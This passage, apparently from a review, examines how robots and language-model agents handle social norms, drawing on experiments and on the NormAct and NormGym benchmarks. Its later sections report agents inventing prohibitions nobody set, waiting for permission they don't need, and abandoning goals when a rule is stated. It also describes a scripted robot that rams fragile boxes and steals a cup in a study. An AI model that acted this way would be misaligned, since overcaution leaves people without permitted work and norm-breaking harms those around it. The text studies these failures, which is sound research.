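| Does nothing | Late, after Oscar has finished | No reaction | Proud, and grateful that Walter let him finish |
| Does nothing | Late, but before Oscar has finished | Greatly annoyed | Guilty, and sorry that he had no help |

If Walter helps, the next team is never annoyed. Doing nothing is better for Oscar only if the next team arrives after he finishes, and Walter has to decide before it knows whether it will. The table gives no probability that the next team will be late and no way to weigh Oscar's pride against that team's annoyance. It also leaves out the option of asking Oscar, who may know that the next team is always late.

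Wilson and colleagues accept that simulation alone often can't settle the choice, because every action may have both good and bad results. They suggest using a norm to choose in such cases. If the appropriate norm is to avoid annoying the next team, Walter should help, and if it is to keep a teammate's morale high, Walter should let Oscar finish. But this still requires deciding which norm is appropriate.

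Their other reason for combining the two methods is more persuasive. A robot can't simulate everything, because there are too many possible sequences and, unlike chess, most social situations have no definite end. With three options at each of ten decisions, Walter would have 59,049 sequences to consider. If Oscar could react to each action in two ways, there would be more than 60 million. A norm can reduce the search by picking out one or two actions in advance. Simulation can show when following the norm would do more harm than good, which a fixed list of conditions may miss.

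### Does asking permission repay the time it takes?

The norm of requesting permission is the clearest case in which solidarity costs efficiency. Wilson and colleagues argue that it may also improve efficiency in the long term. Their argument has the following premises, the last of which they leave implicit:

1. Asking delays Walter's help, so the present job takes longer.
2. If Walter always asks, Oscar becomes confident that it will leave things alone when it has no permission.
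3. Oscar's answer can give Walter information it lacked, and being asked shows Oscar that his wishes count.
4. This confidence and information let the team work faster later, or take on jobs that it could not have done before.
5. The two work together for long enough that these gains exceed the time they lost.

Oscar might answer that he wants the exercise, or that Walter should pick up the orange balls slowly to avoid scuffing them. He might also give Walter permission to help at any time. Wilson and colleagues give an example of a job that requires confidence. They imagine a field where the red balls are food and the yellow ones turn into poisonous gas when touched. Oscar could send Walter there only if he were sure the robot would not pick up a ball without permission.

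Whether a question saves time depends on how likely a mistake is and how long it would take to repair. If a question takes 10 seconds, repairing a scuffed ball takes 5 minutes, and Oscar's answer prevents the damage, asking about each ball saves time on average when Walter would otherwise scuff more than one ball in 30. If one answer covers 20 balls, asking saves time when Walter would scuff more than one in 600. But if Walter would have handled every ball correctly anyway, and no riskier job is coming, the 10 seconds are lost. General permission to help saves Walter from asking again, but it doesn't recover those 10 seconds.

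Wilson and colleagues themselves weaken the second premise by conceding that any consistent behaviour makes a robot predictable and leads to trust. A robot that always helps, or never does, is as predictable as one that always asks:

| Walter's habit | Predictable? | Leaves Oscar's balls alone without permission? | Learns what Oscar wants? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps at once | Yes | No | No | Fastest |
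| Always asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly as fast, if Oscar agrees |
| Never helps | Yes | Yes | No | Slowest |

Asking is therefore preferable because only asking combines restraint with help and gives Oscar a chance to explain what he wants. Predictability is not a reason to prefer it, and neither is restraint alone, since a robot that never helps also leaves Oscar's balls alone. The argument for asking is strongest when Oscar knows something that Walter doesn't, or when Oscar's wishes change from day to day.

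Asking also lets Oscar keep his own part of the work, and research on human groups suggests why this could matter. In *Uniform and Complementary Social Interaction*, Koudenburg, Postmes and colleagues (2015) asked people to recall a group activity in which everyone either acted alike or contributed something unique. Those who recalled unique contributions rated their personal value to the group at 4.12 out of 7, against 3.45 for the others, although both groups felt about equally united. Further experiments indicated that this sense of personal value helps produce solidarity, meaning a feeling of unity and belonging, when people have different roles but not when they all do the same thing. If Walter took over the orange balls, Oscar would lose the division of labour that made his contribution distinct. However, the studies involved no robots.

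Trust may also build less steadily than the repeated simulations assume. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), participants who devised robot behaviours expected their trust to grow gradually, much like training a pet. But one said the trust would be gone if the robot ever knocked even a tiny thing out of place, so a single clumsy mistake by Walter could undo the trust built over months of polite questions.

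Short experiments on when robots should help have had mixed results. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, by Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, the 18 participants worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could. Six workers in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), however, thought help could come too soon and make the work less efficient. Neither study shows whether asking benefits a team over months of work together. Arnold and Scheutz observe in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* that much of the research on people and robots focuses on single tasks and one-on-one encounters, which are poorly suited to testing a claim about long-term relationships.

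Urgent work is the hardest case for the fifth premise, because a delay can do harm that no later gain in trust will make up for. Wilson and colleagues concede that a team cleaning up a toxic spill may have to reconsider its usual norms, but none of their conditions for requesting permission is about urgency. If Walter is idle and capable, nobody else is dealing with the leak, nobody expects Walter to act, and more trust is still desirable, Walter would stop to ask while the spill spread. A designer could prevent the norm from applying in such cases by adding a condition about time or an obligation to help in emergencies.

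Simulation could account for the spreading spill, but it also uses time and energy, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Acting immediately is not always safer, because a robot that rushes in to help may touch a yellow ball. Oscar can avoid much of this problem by telling Walter, before anything spills, when it may act without asking and what it must never touch.

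## Experiments on robots that keep or break norms in human groups

Wilson and colleagues' account of Walter and Oscar predicts how people will feel about a robot that helps, asks or stands idle. Experiments with people can test such predictions. Most record participants' opinions of the robot, usually with a questionnaire. Fewer record their behavior, such as whether they contribute to a common pot, follow the robot's advice or give way to each other. The difference matters because a person can dislike a selfish robot and still cooperate with it.

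### A selfish robot in the band

Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, in *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, had 70 employees of a large energy company play a game called For The Record. Each employee formed a band with two robotic heads of the same model, and the band released five albums. Every player started with one point of instrument skill and none of marketing skill. Before each of the last four albums, every player added a point to one of the two:

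- A point of instrument skill gave the player another six-sided die to roll towards the album's value, which helped the whole band.
- A point of marketing skill gave the player another die to roll for personal income if the album succeeded.

An album succeeded if the band's total was at least as high as the total of two twenty-sided dice, or three dice for the last two albums. After three failures, everybody lost all their earnings. One robot always improved its instrument skill, while the other free-rode by always improving its marketing. The robots otherwise spoke and moved in similar ways.

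By the last album, the cooperative robot rolled five dice for the band, the selfish robot rolled one, and a person who had chosen the instrument twice rolled three. The researchers had secretly fixed the dice so that every band had two failures and two successes before the last album, which then succeeded for half the participants and failed for the other half. Nine fair six-sided dice average 31.5, the same as three twenty-sided dice, so with fair dice the last album would have succeeded about half the time. If the selfish robot had cooperated too, the band would have rolled 13 dice and averaged 45.5.

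Participants rated both robots on scales from 1 to 7. The effect size r runs from 0 (no difference) to 1.

| Rating | Cooperative robot | Selfish robot | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.23 | 3.51 | 0.45 |
| Discomfort | 1.90 | 2.90 | 0.56 |
| Competence, after losing | 4.88 | 3.62 | 0.75 |

The differences in warmth and discomfort were similar whether the band won or lost, but other judgments depended on the result. After a loss, participants blamed the selfish robot's strategy more than bad luck, their own choices or the other robot. After a loss, 34 of 35 preferred the cooperative robot as a future partner, compared with 21 of 35 after a win, which was not significantly different from an even split. The two robots' competence ratings also did not differ significantly after a win.

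The questionnaire also measured how strongly people identified with the group, including their feeling of solidarity with it. Winners averaged 4.27 and losers 3.47, but their trust in the group did not differ significantly. Everyone played with the same two robots, so these figures show the effect of winning rather than of the robots' conduct, and the experiment can't show whether either robot changed how much people cooperated. Participants chose the instrument in 168 of their 280 decisions, or 60%. Correia and colleagues would have needed bands with two robots of the same type to learn whether the selfish robot lowered that figure or the cooperative one raised it.

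### Rule-breaking in a contest

A robot at the University of Waterloo broke rules more openly. Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, reports on 60 people who each competed against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to find objects in a laboratory. Each side had five turns, and participants believed that they would earn two dollars for every object they found. For half of them, the robot broke a norm in each of its last four turns:

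1. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object behind them.
2. It kept searching after its time had run out and used up part of the person's turn.
3. It made a loud noise to celebrate a find, although everyone had instructions to keep quiet for researchers nearby.
4. It took a cup from the person's tray and put it in its own bin.

For the other half, the robot gave up when it could not reach an object or ran out of time. Participants then filled in questionnaires on their willingness to rely on the robot, their discomfort and their enjoyment. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The values here are calculated from the averages and spreads in the thesis.

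| Measure (possible scores) | Norms kept | Norms broken | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.52 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.81 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.53 |

People rated the robot's warmth almost the same whether or not it broke norms, and its competence ratings did not differ significantly. On video, people who faced the rule-breaking robot spoke more and showed more anger, surprise and amusement. One participant was shocked that the robot ignored the note on the boxes, but found the way it knocked them over funny. Skin sensors gave usable data for only 25 people. Among them, those whose robot broke norms showed more signs of arousal during its violations than while reading quietly. The others showed no such difference between the same turns and quiet reading.

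Part of the effect may come from people losing to the robot. The norm-keeping robot could find at most three of its five objects, so its opponents usually won. The rule-breaking robot often won by one object after its theft, which also took two dollars off the person's apparent earnings. In For The Record, losing was enough to reduce people's identification with their group. Testing a robot that breaks the same norms but still loses would separate the effect of norm-breaking from the effect of losing.

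The conference paper on the experiment, *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception of and Trust* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), concludes that people expected the robot to respect two types of norm. Injunctive norms concern what others approve of, such as not stealing, and descriptive norms concern what others usually do, such as keeping quiet in the shared laboratory. Participants rated violations of both types above the midpoint of a severity scale, but only the ratings for the noise and the theft were significantly above it. Each participant experienced all four violations before rating their trust, so the experiment cannot show which type reduced it. The experiment also did not measure cooperation, because the two players were opponents.

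### A poor performer on one's own side

People often judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) tested whether this extends to robots. Psychology students in Sydney watched three cups change places quickly on a screen, then said which one hid a white circle. Two Nao robots, both controlled by a hidden operator, gave advice. The experimenter introduced "Psyc Bot" as the work of psychologists at the students' own university and "Eng Bot" as the work of engineers in Cape Town.

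A first experiment with 18 students tested whether this story made them prefer one robot. The students took advice from the two robots about equally often, but 15 of them chose Psyc Bot for a further task, and they placed their chairs closer to it (136 cm versus 150 cm).

In the second experiment, 72 students played with an accurate robot, which was right in 90% of trials, and an inaccurate one, which was right in 70%. For half the students, the inaccurate robot belonged to their own group. The researchers also varied whether each robot looked warm, with open arms and a direct gaze, or cold, but this had no significant effect. The table shows how far students sat from each robot, in centimetres. The first row was calculated from the published overall averages.

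| Which robot was accurate | Distance from own group's robot | Distance from outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Own group's robot | 147 | 144 |
| Outsider | 151 | 134 |

Steain and colleagues conclude that there was a black sheep effect, because students with an inaccurate robot from their own group sat significantly closer to the outsider. But that outsider was also the better player. The relevant comparison is between an inaccurate robot from one's own group (151 cm) and an inaccurate outsider (144 cm). The 7 cm difference could easily be due to chance, since individual distances typically varied by about 30 cm.

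The questionnaire results have the same problem. Ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness and warmth showed a statistical interaction between group and accuracy that accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation not explained by other factors. Because every student met one accurate and one inaccurate robot, this interaction would also appear if students preferred the better player, whichever group it belonged to. The paper describes the inaccurate ingroup robot as rated lower than the inaccurate outgroup robot, but the interaction does not test that difference.

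During the game, students seemed more lenient towards their own group's robot. They followed an inaccurate outsider robot's advice less often than an accurate one's, but accuracy made no significant difference to how often they followed their own robot's advice. The "deviant" robot gave bad advice but didn't cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a robot from their own group that stole or jumped a queue.

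In *Our Robots, Our Team*, participants behaved more morally towards players they considered useful to the group or a cohesive part of it, but only if those players were on their own team.

### Robots that adapt to a group

In all three of these experiments, the robot followed a plan that people could not change. Yotaro Fuse, at Kansai University in Japan, instead built robots that learn a norm from the group they join. *Group Norm-Aware Robot That Obeys Implicit Rules in Human Groups* (Fuse, 2022) uses a quiz with no right answers. Players add dots to a box on a screen until they think it contains, for example, "a considerably large number of dots". They then see each other's answers and repeat the quiz, for five rounds in all.

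The robot chooses among 101 possible answers by reinforcement learning. After each round, every possible answer s earns a reward that depends on how close it is to the answers sₖ of the other players:

R(s) = Σₖ exp(−(s − sₖ)² / 2σ²)

With σ² = 100, as in the first experiment with a robot, an answer that matches another player's earns 1 from that player, one 10 dots away earns 0.61, and one 30 dots away earns only 0.01. If two people answer 40 and 60, the robot gains most from answering 50, which earns 1.21. If they answer 30 and 70, it does better to match one of them, because 50 would earn only 0.27. The robot also considers earlier rounds but gives them less weight.

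*A Robot in a Human–Robot Group Learns Group Norms and Makes Decisions* (Fuse, Takenouchi and Tokumaru, 2020) first reported the experiment, in which a robot about 20 cm tall joined each of seven pairs of people. Answers converged in all seven groups, and the average variance, a measure of how far apart the answers were, fell from 347 to 50. For comparison, four people answered without seeing anyone else's answers, and the researchers combined their results into 16 imaginary groups of three. The average variance in these groups fell only from 107 to 88.

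The comparison exaggerates the evidence for a norm. The researchers deliberately paired people who disagreed, so the real groups had more room to converge. The 16 imaginary groups are not independent, since they all draw on the same four people. Part of the convergence came from the robot, which the formula rewards for agreeing. And if a person's answer changed, the other person could have been the cause.

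To address this last problem, Fuse placed each of 14 students in a group with two robots and no other people. One robot started 20 dots above the student's first answer and the other started 20 dots below it. Between the first and second rounds, students changed their answers much more than when they took the quiz alone (d = 1.19), and nine of them seemed to copy a robot's earlier answer. Changes between later rounds did not differ significantly from those in the quiz taken alone. At the end, students were more reluctant to give their first answer than their last one (d = 1.20), which suggests that the experience had changed what they thought was appropriate.

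This is a change in behaviour, and the best evidence in these experiments that robots can help to create a norm that people follow. However, the solo quiz asked about "comparatively" many dots and the group quiz about "considerably" many, so the wording might explain some of the difference. The norm also resembles Bicchieri's conventions more than it resembles queuing, because nobody gives up money or time by adding ten more dots. The result therefore might not extend to norms that require a sacrifice, such as waiting one's turn.

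### Helping with and without an invitation

Two experiments from 2026 compare robots that wait for a request with robots that take the initiative, which is close to Walter's choice between asking Oscar and simply helping. In *When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026), 28 pairs of people tried to solve the puzzles of an escape room within an hour. They were joined by a child-sized humanoid robot that used a language model and could look up facts about the room. For half the pairs, the robot passed on scheduled hints but otherwise replied only when someone said its name. For the others, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds of silence.

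Pairs had about 98 exchanges with the proactive robot and 29 with the one that waited. Thirteen of 14 pairs solved all the puzzles with the robot that waited, compared with 10 of 14 with the proactive one. Vitry and colleagues report p = .077, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. But this figure matches a calculation that counts all 56 participants separately, although partners succeed or fail together. Counting pairs instead gives a probability of about 33%, so the experiment provides little evidence that either robot helped pairs succeed more. Ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly on average.

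In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a seven-layer tower of coloured blocks from memory. They worked alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with a proactive robot that brought blocks and pointed out errors unasked. The task took longer with a robot's help, yet 67% preferred the proactive robot and 78% judged it the most useful. People may therefore like help that slows them down, which supports Wilson and colleagues' view that speed alone is a poor measure of a team. Preferences for help may also depend on how people imagine it. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, 11 participants liked the idea of asking for help and 11 liked the idea of active assistance.

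Walter would ask permission before each act, but none of these robots did. Asking permission means offering to act and then waiting for an answer, whereas the robots that waited for a request made no offer. The escape-room robot did ask, after a silence, whether it could help, but it also spoke uninvited, so its results combine the effects of both.

People may feel less free to decide for themselves even when a robot speaks politely. *The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation* compared supportive and assertive speech in a Pepper robot that brainstormed with 20 pairs of people. The pairs produced about as many ideas either way (5.70 and 5.90), but people felt slightly more frustrated in their autonomy with the supportive robot (2.43 against 2.03, d = 0.64). This result is a reason to doubt polite scripts, but it doesn't justify assertive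 ones, because it is borderline (p = .050) and the analysis again treats partners as independent.

### Effects on how people treat each other

A robot can affect relations between its teammates even if they never discuss it. Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Robot-Assisted Tower Construction*, with 124 participants and a robot that handed out wooden blocks for a building task. An uneven distribution made people report less satisfaction with their relationship with each other, although the robot, not their partner, had decided who got the blocks. A designer could respond by setting a minimum share for each person, though this might reduce output.

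The clearest evidence of a change in cooperation comes from a driving experiment. In *Emergence and Collapse of Reciprocity in Semiautomatic Driving Coordination Experiments with Humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people in 150 pairs remotely drive small robotic vehicles towards each other. Each driver wanted to arrive quickly, but one had to give way. Over repeated meetings, drivers could take turns giving way, a simple norm of reciprocity.

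Automatic braking made drivers give way more often. Automatic steering, which avoided collisions, stopped reciprocity from developing, and drivers pursued their own advantage. The effect persisted after the researchers switched the steering aid off. Letting drivers send messages did not restore reciprocity, because drivers with the steering aid rarely sent any.

Shirado and colleagues suggest that braking supports a person's decision, while steering replaces it. If a machine prevents the crash, a driver who insists on going first takes little risk, and the other driver's concession no longer looks like a favour to return. The steering aid removed the situation in which people would have learned a norm, though it broke none itself, much as a metro barrier removes a passenger's choice whether to pay. Unlike the game with the selfish robot, the experiment measured behaviour directly and had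 a comparison group, but it tested driving aids rather than a robot that acts as a member of a team.

Robots may also weaken norms that people already have. In *Robots' Ability to Learn from Errors*, Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues (2026) surveyed people online about a cashier that undercharges by mistake. People were more willing to report the error if the cashier was a robot that could learn from it than if the robot could not. Emotional reactions explained some or all of the effect. According to the University of Turku's October 2026 article about the research, *Are you willing to steal from a robot?*, a slow-learning robot increased dishonesty but a slow-learning human cashier did not.

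One possible explanation is that reporting a mistake to a machine that cannot learn may seem pointless, because it will not prevent the next one. But this would also apply to a human who learns slowly, unless customers also worry that the person will get into trouble. Neither account of the survey gives the number of participants or the size of the effect. The survey also asked people to imagine the situation, and they might act differently with real money. If the effect is real, a robot's limitations could make people less likely to follow norms even when the robot follows them perfectly.

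### Short sessions and scripted robots

*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* notes that earlier experiments found that people viewed robots more positively when they followed norms, but only in specific scenarios. The studies in which robots were present differ widely in how long people spent with the robots and in what determined the robots' behavior.

| Study | Time or rounds together | What determined the robot's conduct | Behaviour measured |
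|---|---|---|---|
| Correia and colleagues | Five rounds | Two fixed strategies | Contributions to the band |
| Lawrence | At most 25 minutes of play | A script and hidden operators | Speech, expressions, movements |
| Steain and colleagues | Under 30 minutes | A script and a hidden operator | Advice taken, seating distance |
| Fuse | Five rounds | Learning from the group's answers | Changes in answers |
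| Vitry and colleagues | Up to an hour | A language model with a fixed rule for when to speak | Puzzles solved, exchanges |

None of these sessions lasted long enough for a reputation to develop over weeks, or for a team to recover after a robot's mistake. Surprise may explain part of the reaction to a robot that steals a cup. People who worked with it every day might get used to its habits or refuse to work with it.

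Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 30 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect as large as Lawrence's effect on trust only about half the time. A result that just reaches significance in a sample this small is also likely to overstate the effect. The larger difference in discomfort is therefore more credible than the differences in trust and enjoyment.

Field observation reaches more people, though usually for even less time. *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes 2,714 people who passed a robot guide in a Japanese shopping mall. About 15% interacted with it, for 48 seconds on average. People whose individual characteristics made them seem unlikely to approach the robot were more likely to do so if others in their group had. This may be because companions share an interest in robots. But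 if people copy each other, a work team's first reactions to a robot could become the team's norm for treating it, which experiments with one person at a time can't show.

Scripts let researchers treat every participant the same way, but they leave out the mistakes of a robot that has to recognise norms by itself. Fetch rammed the boxes on purpose and announced its theft with a joke. A norm-governed robot would more often break a norm by misreading the scene, as the Nao with SONAR did when it treated people as captains while the hat was still on the table. People might forgive such errors more easily than a theft, or find them harder to predict. The SONAR experiment tested a working norm-governed architecture, but each participant talked to the robot alone, so it could not measure cooperation within a group.

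## The cost of norms in task efficiency

A robot that queues for a parcel collects it later than one that pushes in. Ratings of the robot's warmth or trustworthiness don't measure this delay, which would matter to a hospital that bought the robot to save staff time. The effect on efficiency depends on whether the hospital measures the robot's own speed, the total time everyone at the counter spends waiting, or the robot's performance over hundreds of errands among the same people. A norm that slows the robot down may leave the group's total waiting time unchanged, and may even improve the robot's performance in the long run.

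### A queue in seconds

Suppose a robot joins a line of five people just as a counter opens, and every customer, including the robot, takes 10 seconds to serve. The table compares three cases: the robot waits its turn, it goes first and nobody objects, or it goes first after an argument that stops service for 15 seconds.

| What the robot does | Robot's wait | Total wait of the five people | Total wait of all six | Time until everyone is served |
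|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its turn | 50 s | 100 s | 150 s | 60 s |
| Goes first, no dispute | 0 s | 150 s | 150 s | 60 s |
| Goes first, 15-second dispute | 15 s | 225 s | 240 s | 75 s |

If the robot cuts ahead of five people in a queue and nobody objects, it saves 50 seconds and delays each person by 10 seconds, so the total waiting time stays the same. A designer who measured only the robot's speed would record a 50-second gain, even though the group as a whole saved no time. If there is a dispute, the robot still saves 35 seconds, but the group as a whole loses 90.

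When a robot pushes to the front of a queue, its gain and the others' loss cancel out only if everyone takes equally long to serve. If n people take s seconds each and the robot takes r seconds, pushing in saves the robot ns seconds and adds nr seconds to the others' combined wait. Total waiting therefore changes by n(r − s). With five people who take 10 seconds each, a robot that needs only 2 seconds would reduce total waiting by 40 seconds if it went first, so here the queueing norm makes the group wait longer. A robot that needs 30 seconds would increase total waiting by 100 seconds. A 15-second dispute would delay the five people and the robot by a combined 90 seconds, which is more than the quick robot saves. The group benefits only if people accept that anyone with a quick errand may go first, as they do at an express checkout.

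How large a penalty would keep the 10-second robot in line? Let q be the probability that people object, and suppose each objection brings both the 15-second dispute and a penalty that is worth λ seconds to the robot. Its expected gain from pushing in is

50 − q(15 + λ)

which is negative if λ > 50/q − 15. The penalty has to exceed 35 seconds if people always object, 85 if they object half the time, and 485 if they object one time in ten.

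The dispute partly deters the robot, but it also takes up the five people's time, whereas a deduction from the robot's score takes up nobody's. If the dispute were the only penalty, it would have to last more than 50 seconds to deter the robot, even if it were certain to occur. That would take more than 300 seconds in total from the robot and the five people.

A robot that saves time by pushing in may lose that time on later errands. Suppose the clerk remembers the dispute and makes the robot wait an extra 20 seconds on each later visit. After two of these visits, the robot has lost 40 seconds, more than the 35 it gained. Measuring a single errand would miss this loss and any later benefit of asking permission.

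### Minimum shares for teammates

In theory, fairness norms can also reduce a team's output. If a robot hands out parts to two workers, the team produces most when the faster worker gets everything, but the slower one may resent it, as people did when a robot distributed blocks unevenly in the tower-building experiment. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that guarantees each worker a minimum share.

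The algorithm starts with no information about which worker is better. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. For each worker, it adds the average score so far to a bonus that shrinks as that worker gets more turns, then picks the worker with the higher total. The bonus keeps the algorithm from dropping a worker after a few bad turns.

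The minimum share reserves some turns for each worker. With a minimum of 25%, each worker has one reserved turn in every four, and the algorithm assigns the other two freely, so the better worker can get up to 75% of the turns. With a minimum of 33%, one turn in three is free, and with 50%, none is.

If one worker always scored 100 per turn and the other 60, guaranteeing each at least 25% of the turns would limit the team's average to 90 per turn. A 33% minimum would limit it to 86.7, and a 50% minimum to 80. Claure and colleagues expected a loss of this kind when they tested an algorithm with such a minimum on pairs of people playing a cooperative version of Tetris online. The algorithm decided who controlled the falling pieces in each of 30 turns.

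Team scores did not differ significantly between the three minimums, and the median score was higher with fairer shares. This may be because skill was not fixed. Weaker players tended to score less per turn with the 25% minimum, perhaps because they put in less effort when they had fewer turns.

The experiment doesn't rule out that fairness reduces efficiency. With 45 to 49 teams for each minimum, a loss of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed. The shares also differed less than the rules allowed. With the 33% minimum, both players received nearly the same number of pieces, and even with the 25% minimum, the weaker player received less than 30% only in some games. Claure and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the algorithm loses while it learns who is better, but they measure this loss only on the free turns, so the proof leaves out any loss caused by the minimum itself.

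The benefit was also modest. Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum (p = .037), but the difference between 50% and 25% was not quite significant (p = .061). The paper reports p = .025 for the overall comparison of trust, but its test statistic corresponds to about .045. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly among the three minimums. The game also involved no physical robot, and people might react differently to one that passes them over in person.

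### Norms that planners overlook

Tests of language models measure how many tasks the models complete rather than how long they take. NormAct, which Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks such as crossing a road or eating from a shared bowl. They checked that every scene has at least one plan that reaches the goal and follows the norm, so compliance may take extra steps but never makes the goal impossible.

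When given only the errand, the three models together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. They reached the goal but broke the norm in 779 of the 1,650 trials. The table shows how hints changed the results. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Instruction | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached | Norm kept but goal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
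| Errand only | 24.7% | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| With a broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| With the rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

When the models kept the norm, they were about as likely to reach the goal with hints as without them. They missed it in 18% of these trials with only the errand, 21% with the reminder and 21% with the rule. The last column triples largely because the models kept the norm much more often with hints, so the increase does not show that attention to norms makes models neglect their goals.

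In some tasks, however, hints did reduce task performance, because the models often gave up on the goal when a rule prohibited one way of reaching it. In one task, a lost agent has to ask for directions, and some people nearby are deep in conversation while another person is free. Stating the rule against interrupting raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. The share of trials in which the models interrupted nobody but also didn't ask for directions rose from 12.7% to 50%. In another task, a thirsty guest must not take a friend's belongings without permission. With the rule stated, the models never took a drink without permission, but they asked for one in only 59.3% of trials.

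Zhao and colleagues also had a language model assign a cause to each failure. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials with no hint to 32.8% with the reminder and 12.5% with the rule. Failures labelled as a trade-off between goal and norm rose from 6.8% of trials to 18.0% and then 21.9%. As a share of failures, trade-offs grew from about 9% with no hint to 44% with the rule.

A plan receives the trade-off label if it seems to sacrifice the goal for the norm or the norm for the goal. This includes plans that follow the norm without accounting for the errand, so the label doesn't show that the model deliberately weighed the two. The labels are also imperfect. A human checker, who could see the model's label before deciding, agreed with 97 of 120. And once the instruction states the rule, a labeller is less likely to conclude that the planner failed to recognise it, so part of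 the shift may come from how the labels are defined.

Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro suggest that models have often learned a norm but fail to detect that it applies. Compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1% when the errand came with a plain description of the scene, for example that several people were standing in a line near the pickup point. This was almost as high as the 70.4% the model reached when given the rule. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%.

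Not all the descriptions were neutral. The one about a friend's bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to go in, which comes close to stating the norm. The descriptions also lowered goal achievement from 77.6% to 67.5%.

A planner can also violate a norm because the norm applies only after the task is finished. Without hints, the models reached the goal in more than 60% of trials in each task, but they never returned the mop after cleaning the floor or washed the bowl after eating, which would have taken only a few more actions. An episode ends as soon as the planner determines that its task is complete, so a planner that treats the meal as the whole task stops before washing the bowl.

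### Norms that newcomers have to learn

The rules in NormGym are arbitrary, so a model cannot know them in advance. For example, agents may have to leave by the left door or move only on even-numbered turns. The newcomer has 200 steps in a simulated café to work out the rule, while at least one other agent repeatedly breaks it. Li and colleagues then test the newcomer in the same café and in an unfamiliar setting, without letting it revise what it has learned. They arrange each test so that the shortest route to the newcomer's two goals breaks the norm.

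The table shows results in the café. Task success gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals, while joint success requires reaching both goals without a violation.

| Newcomer | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Route planner without the norm | 100% | 0% |
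| Route planner with the norm | 100% | 100% |

The route planner with the norm shows that a robot can comply without losing any tasks. Knowing the norm raised GPT-5.6 Sol's task success from 86.3% to 99.7%. A model that doesn't know the norm may hesitate, take detours around places it could safely enter, or wait for permission it doesn't need.

Models also invent prohibitions. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. In one case, the model correctly worked out that a queue bent to the left, but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. Extra rules like these can make an agent's route longer without benefiting anyone.

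Newcomers learned most from being sanctioned themselves. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that agents were not allowed to move within a distance of six from an agent of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, yet it kept the belief until it was sanctioned for one of its own moves. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

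Learning this way burdens the group because the newcomer has to break the norm to learn it. The models' beliefs improved mainly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations continued. Further training raised a small model's joint success on unfamiliar norms from zero to at most 13.7%, but did not make it learn much more from what happened to others.

Other agents in the café also took longer to reach their goals, and earned less, when the newcomer ran on a weaker model. But weaker models also collide more often, and when two agents enter the same space, one has to move to a neighbouring space and then find its way back. Some of the delay and lost earnings comes from these collisions, and the results don't show how much comes from broken norms.

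Penalties reduced task performance even more for agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained a separate agent for each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, one of their two designs had 100% task success and 6.7% joint success. With a penalty of 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, task success fell to 10.7%, while joint success rose only to 8.0%. The agents trained with penalties chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and in nearly one in five tests they did nothing but wait.

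These agents stood still because they had not learned which moves were safe. The size of the penalty explains why the parcel robot stayed away from the counter, but it does not explain this result. Agents received 10 points for each goal and lost 0.1 for each step, so an agent that knew the norm would have earned more by completing its task than by standing still. An extra reward for each step towards the goal raised task success to 39.0%, but joint success reached only 8.7%.

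### Oversight or deliberate trade-off

These scores are weak evidence that language models prioritize their tasks over norms, because deliberately breaking a norm in NormGym could not have raised a model's score. The models' instructions included the penalty for a violation, which is 20 points, as much as both goals are worth together. A shortcut can save at most 10 points over a whole test. A model that had the norm and aimed for the highest score would therefore have followed it. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when given the norm, which suggests that most of its failures came from lacking that information.

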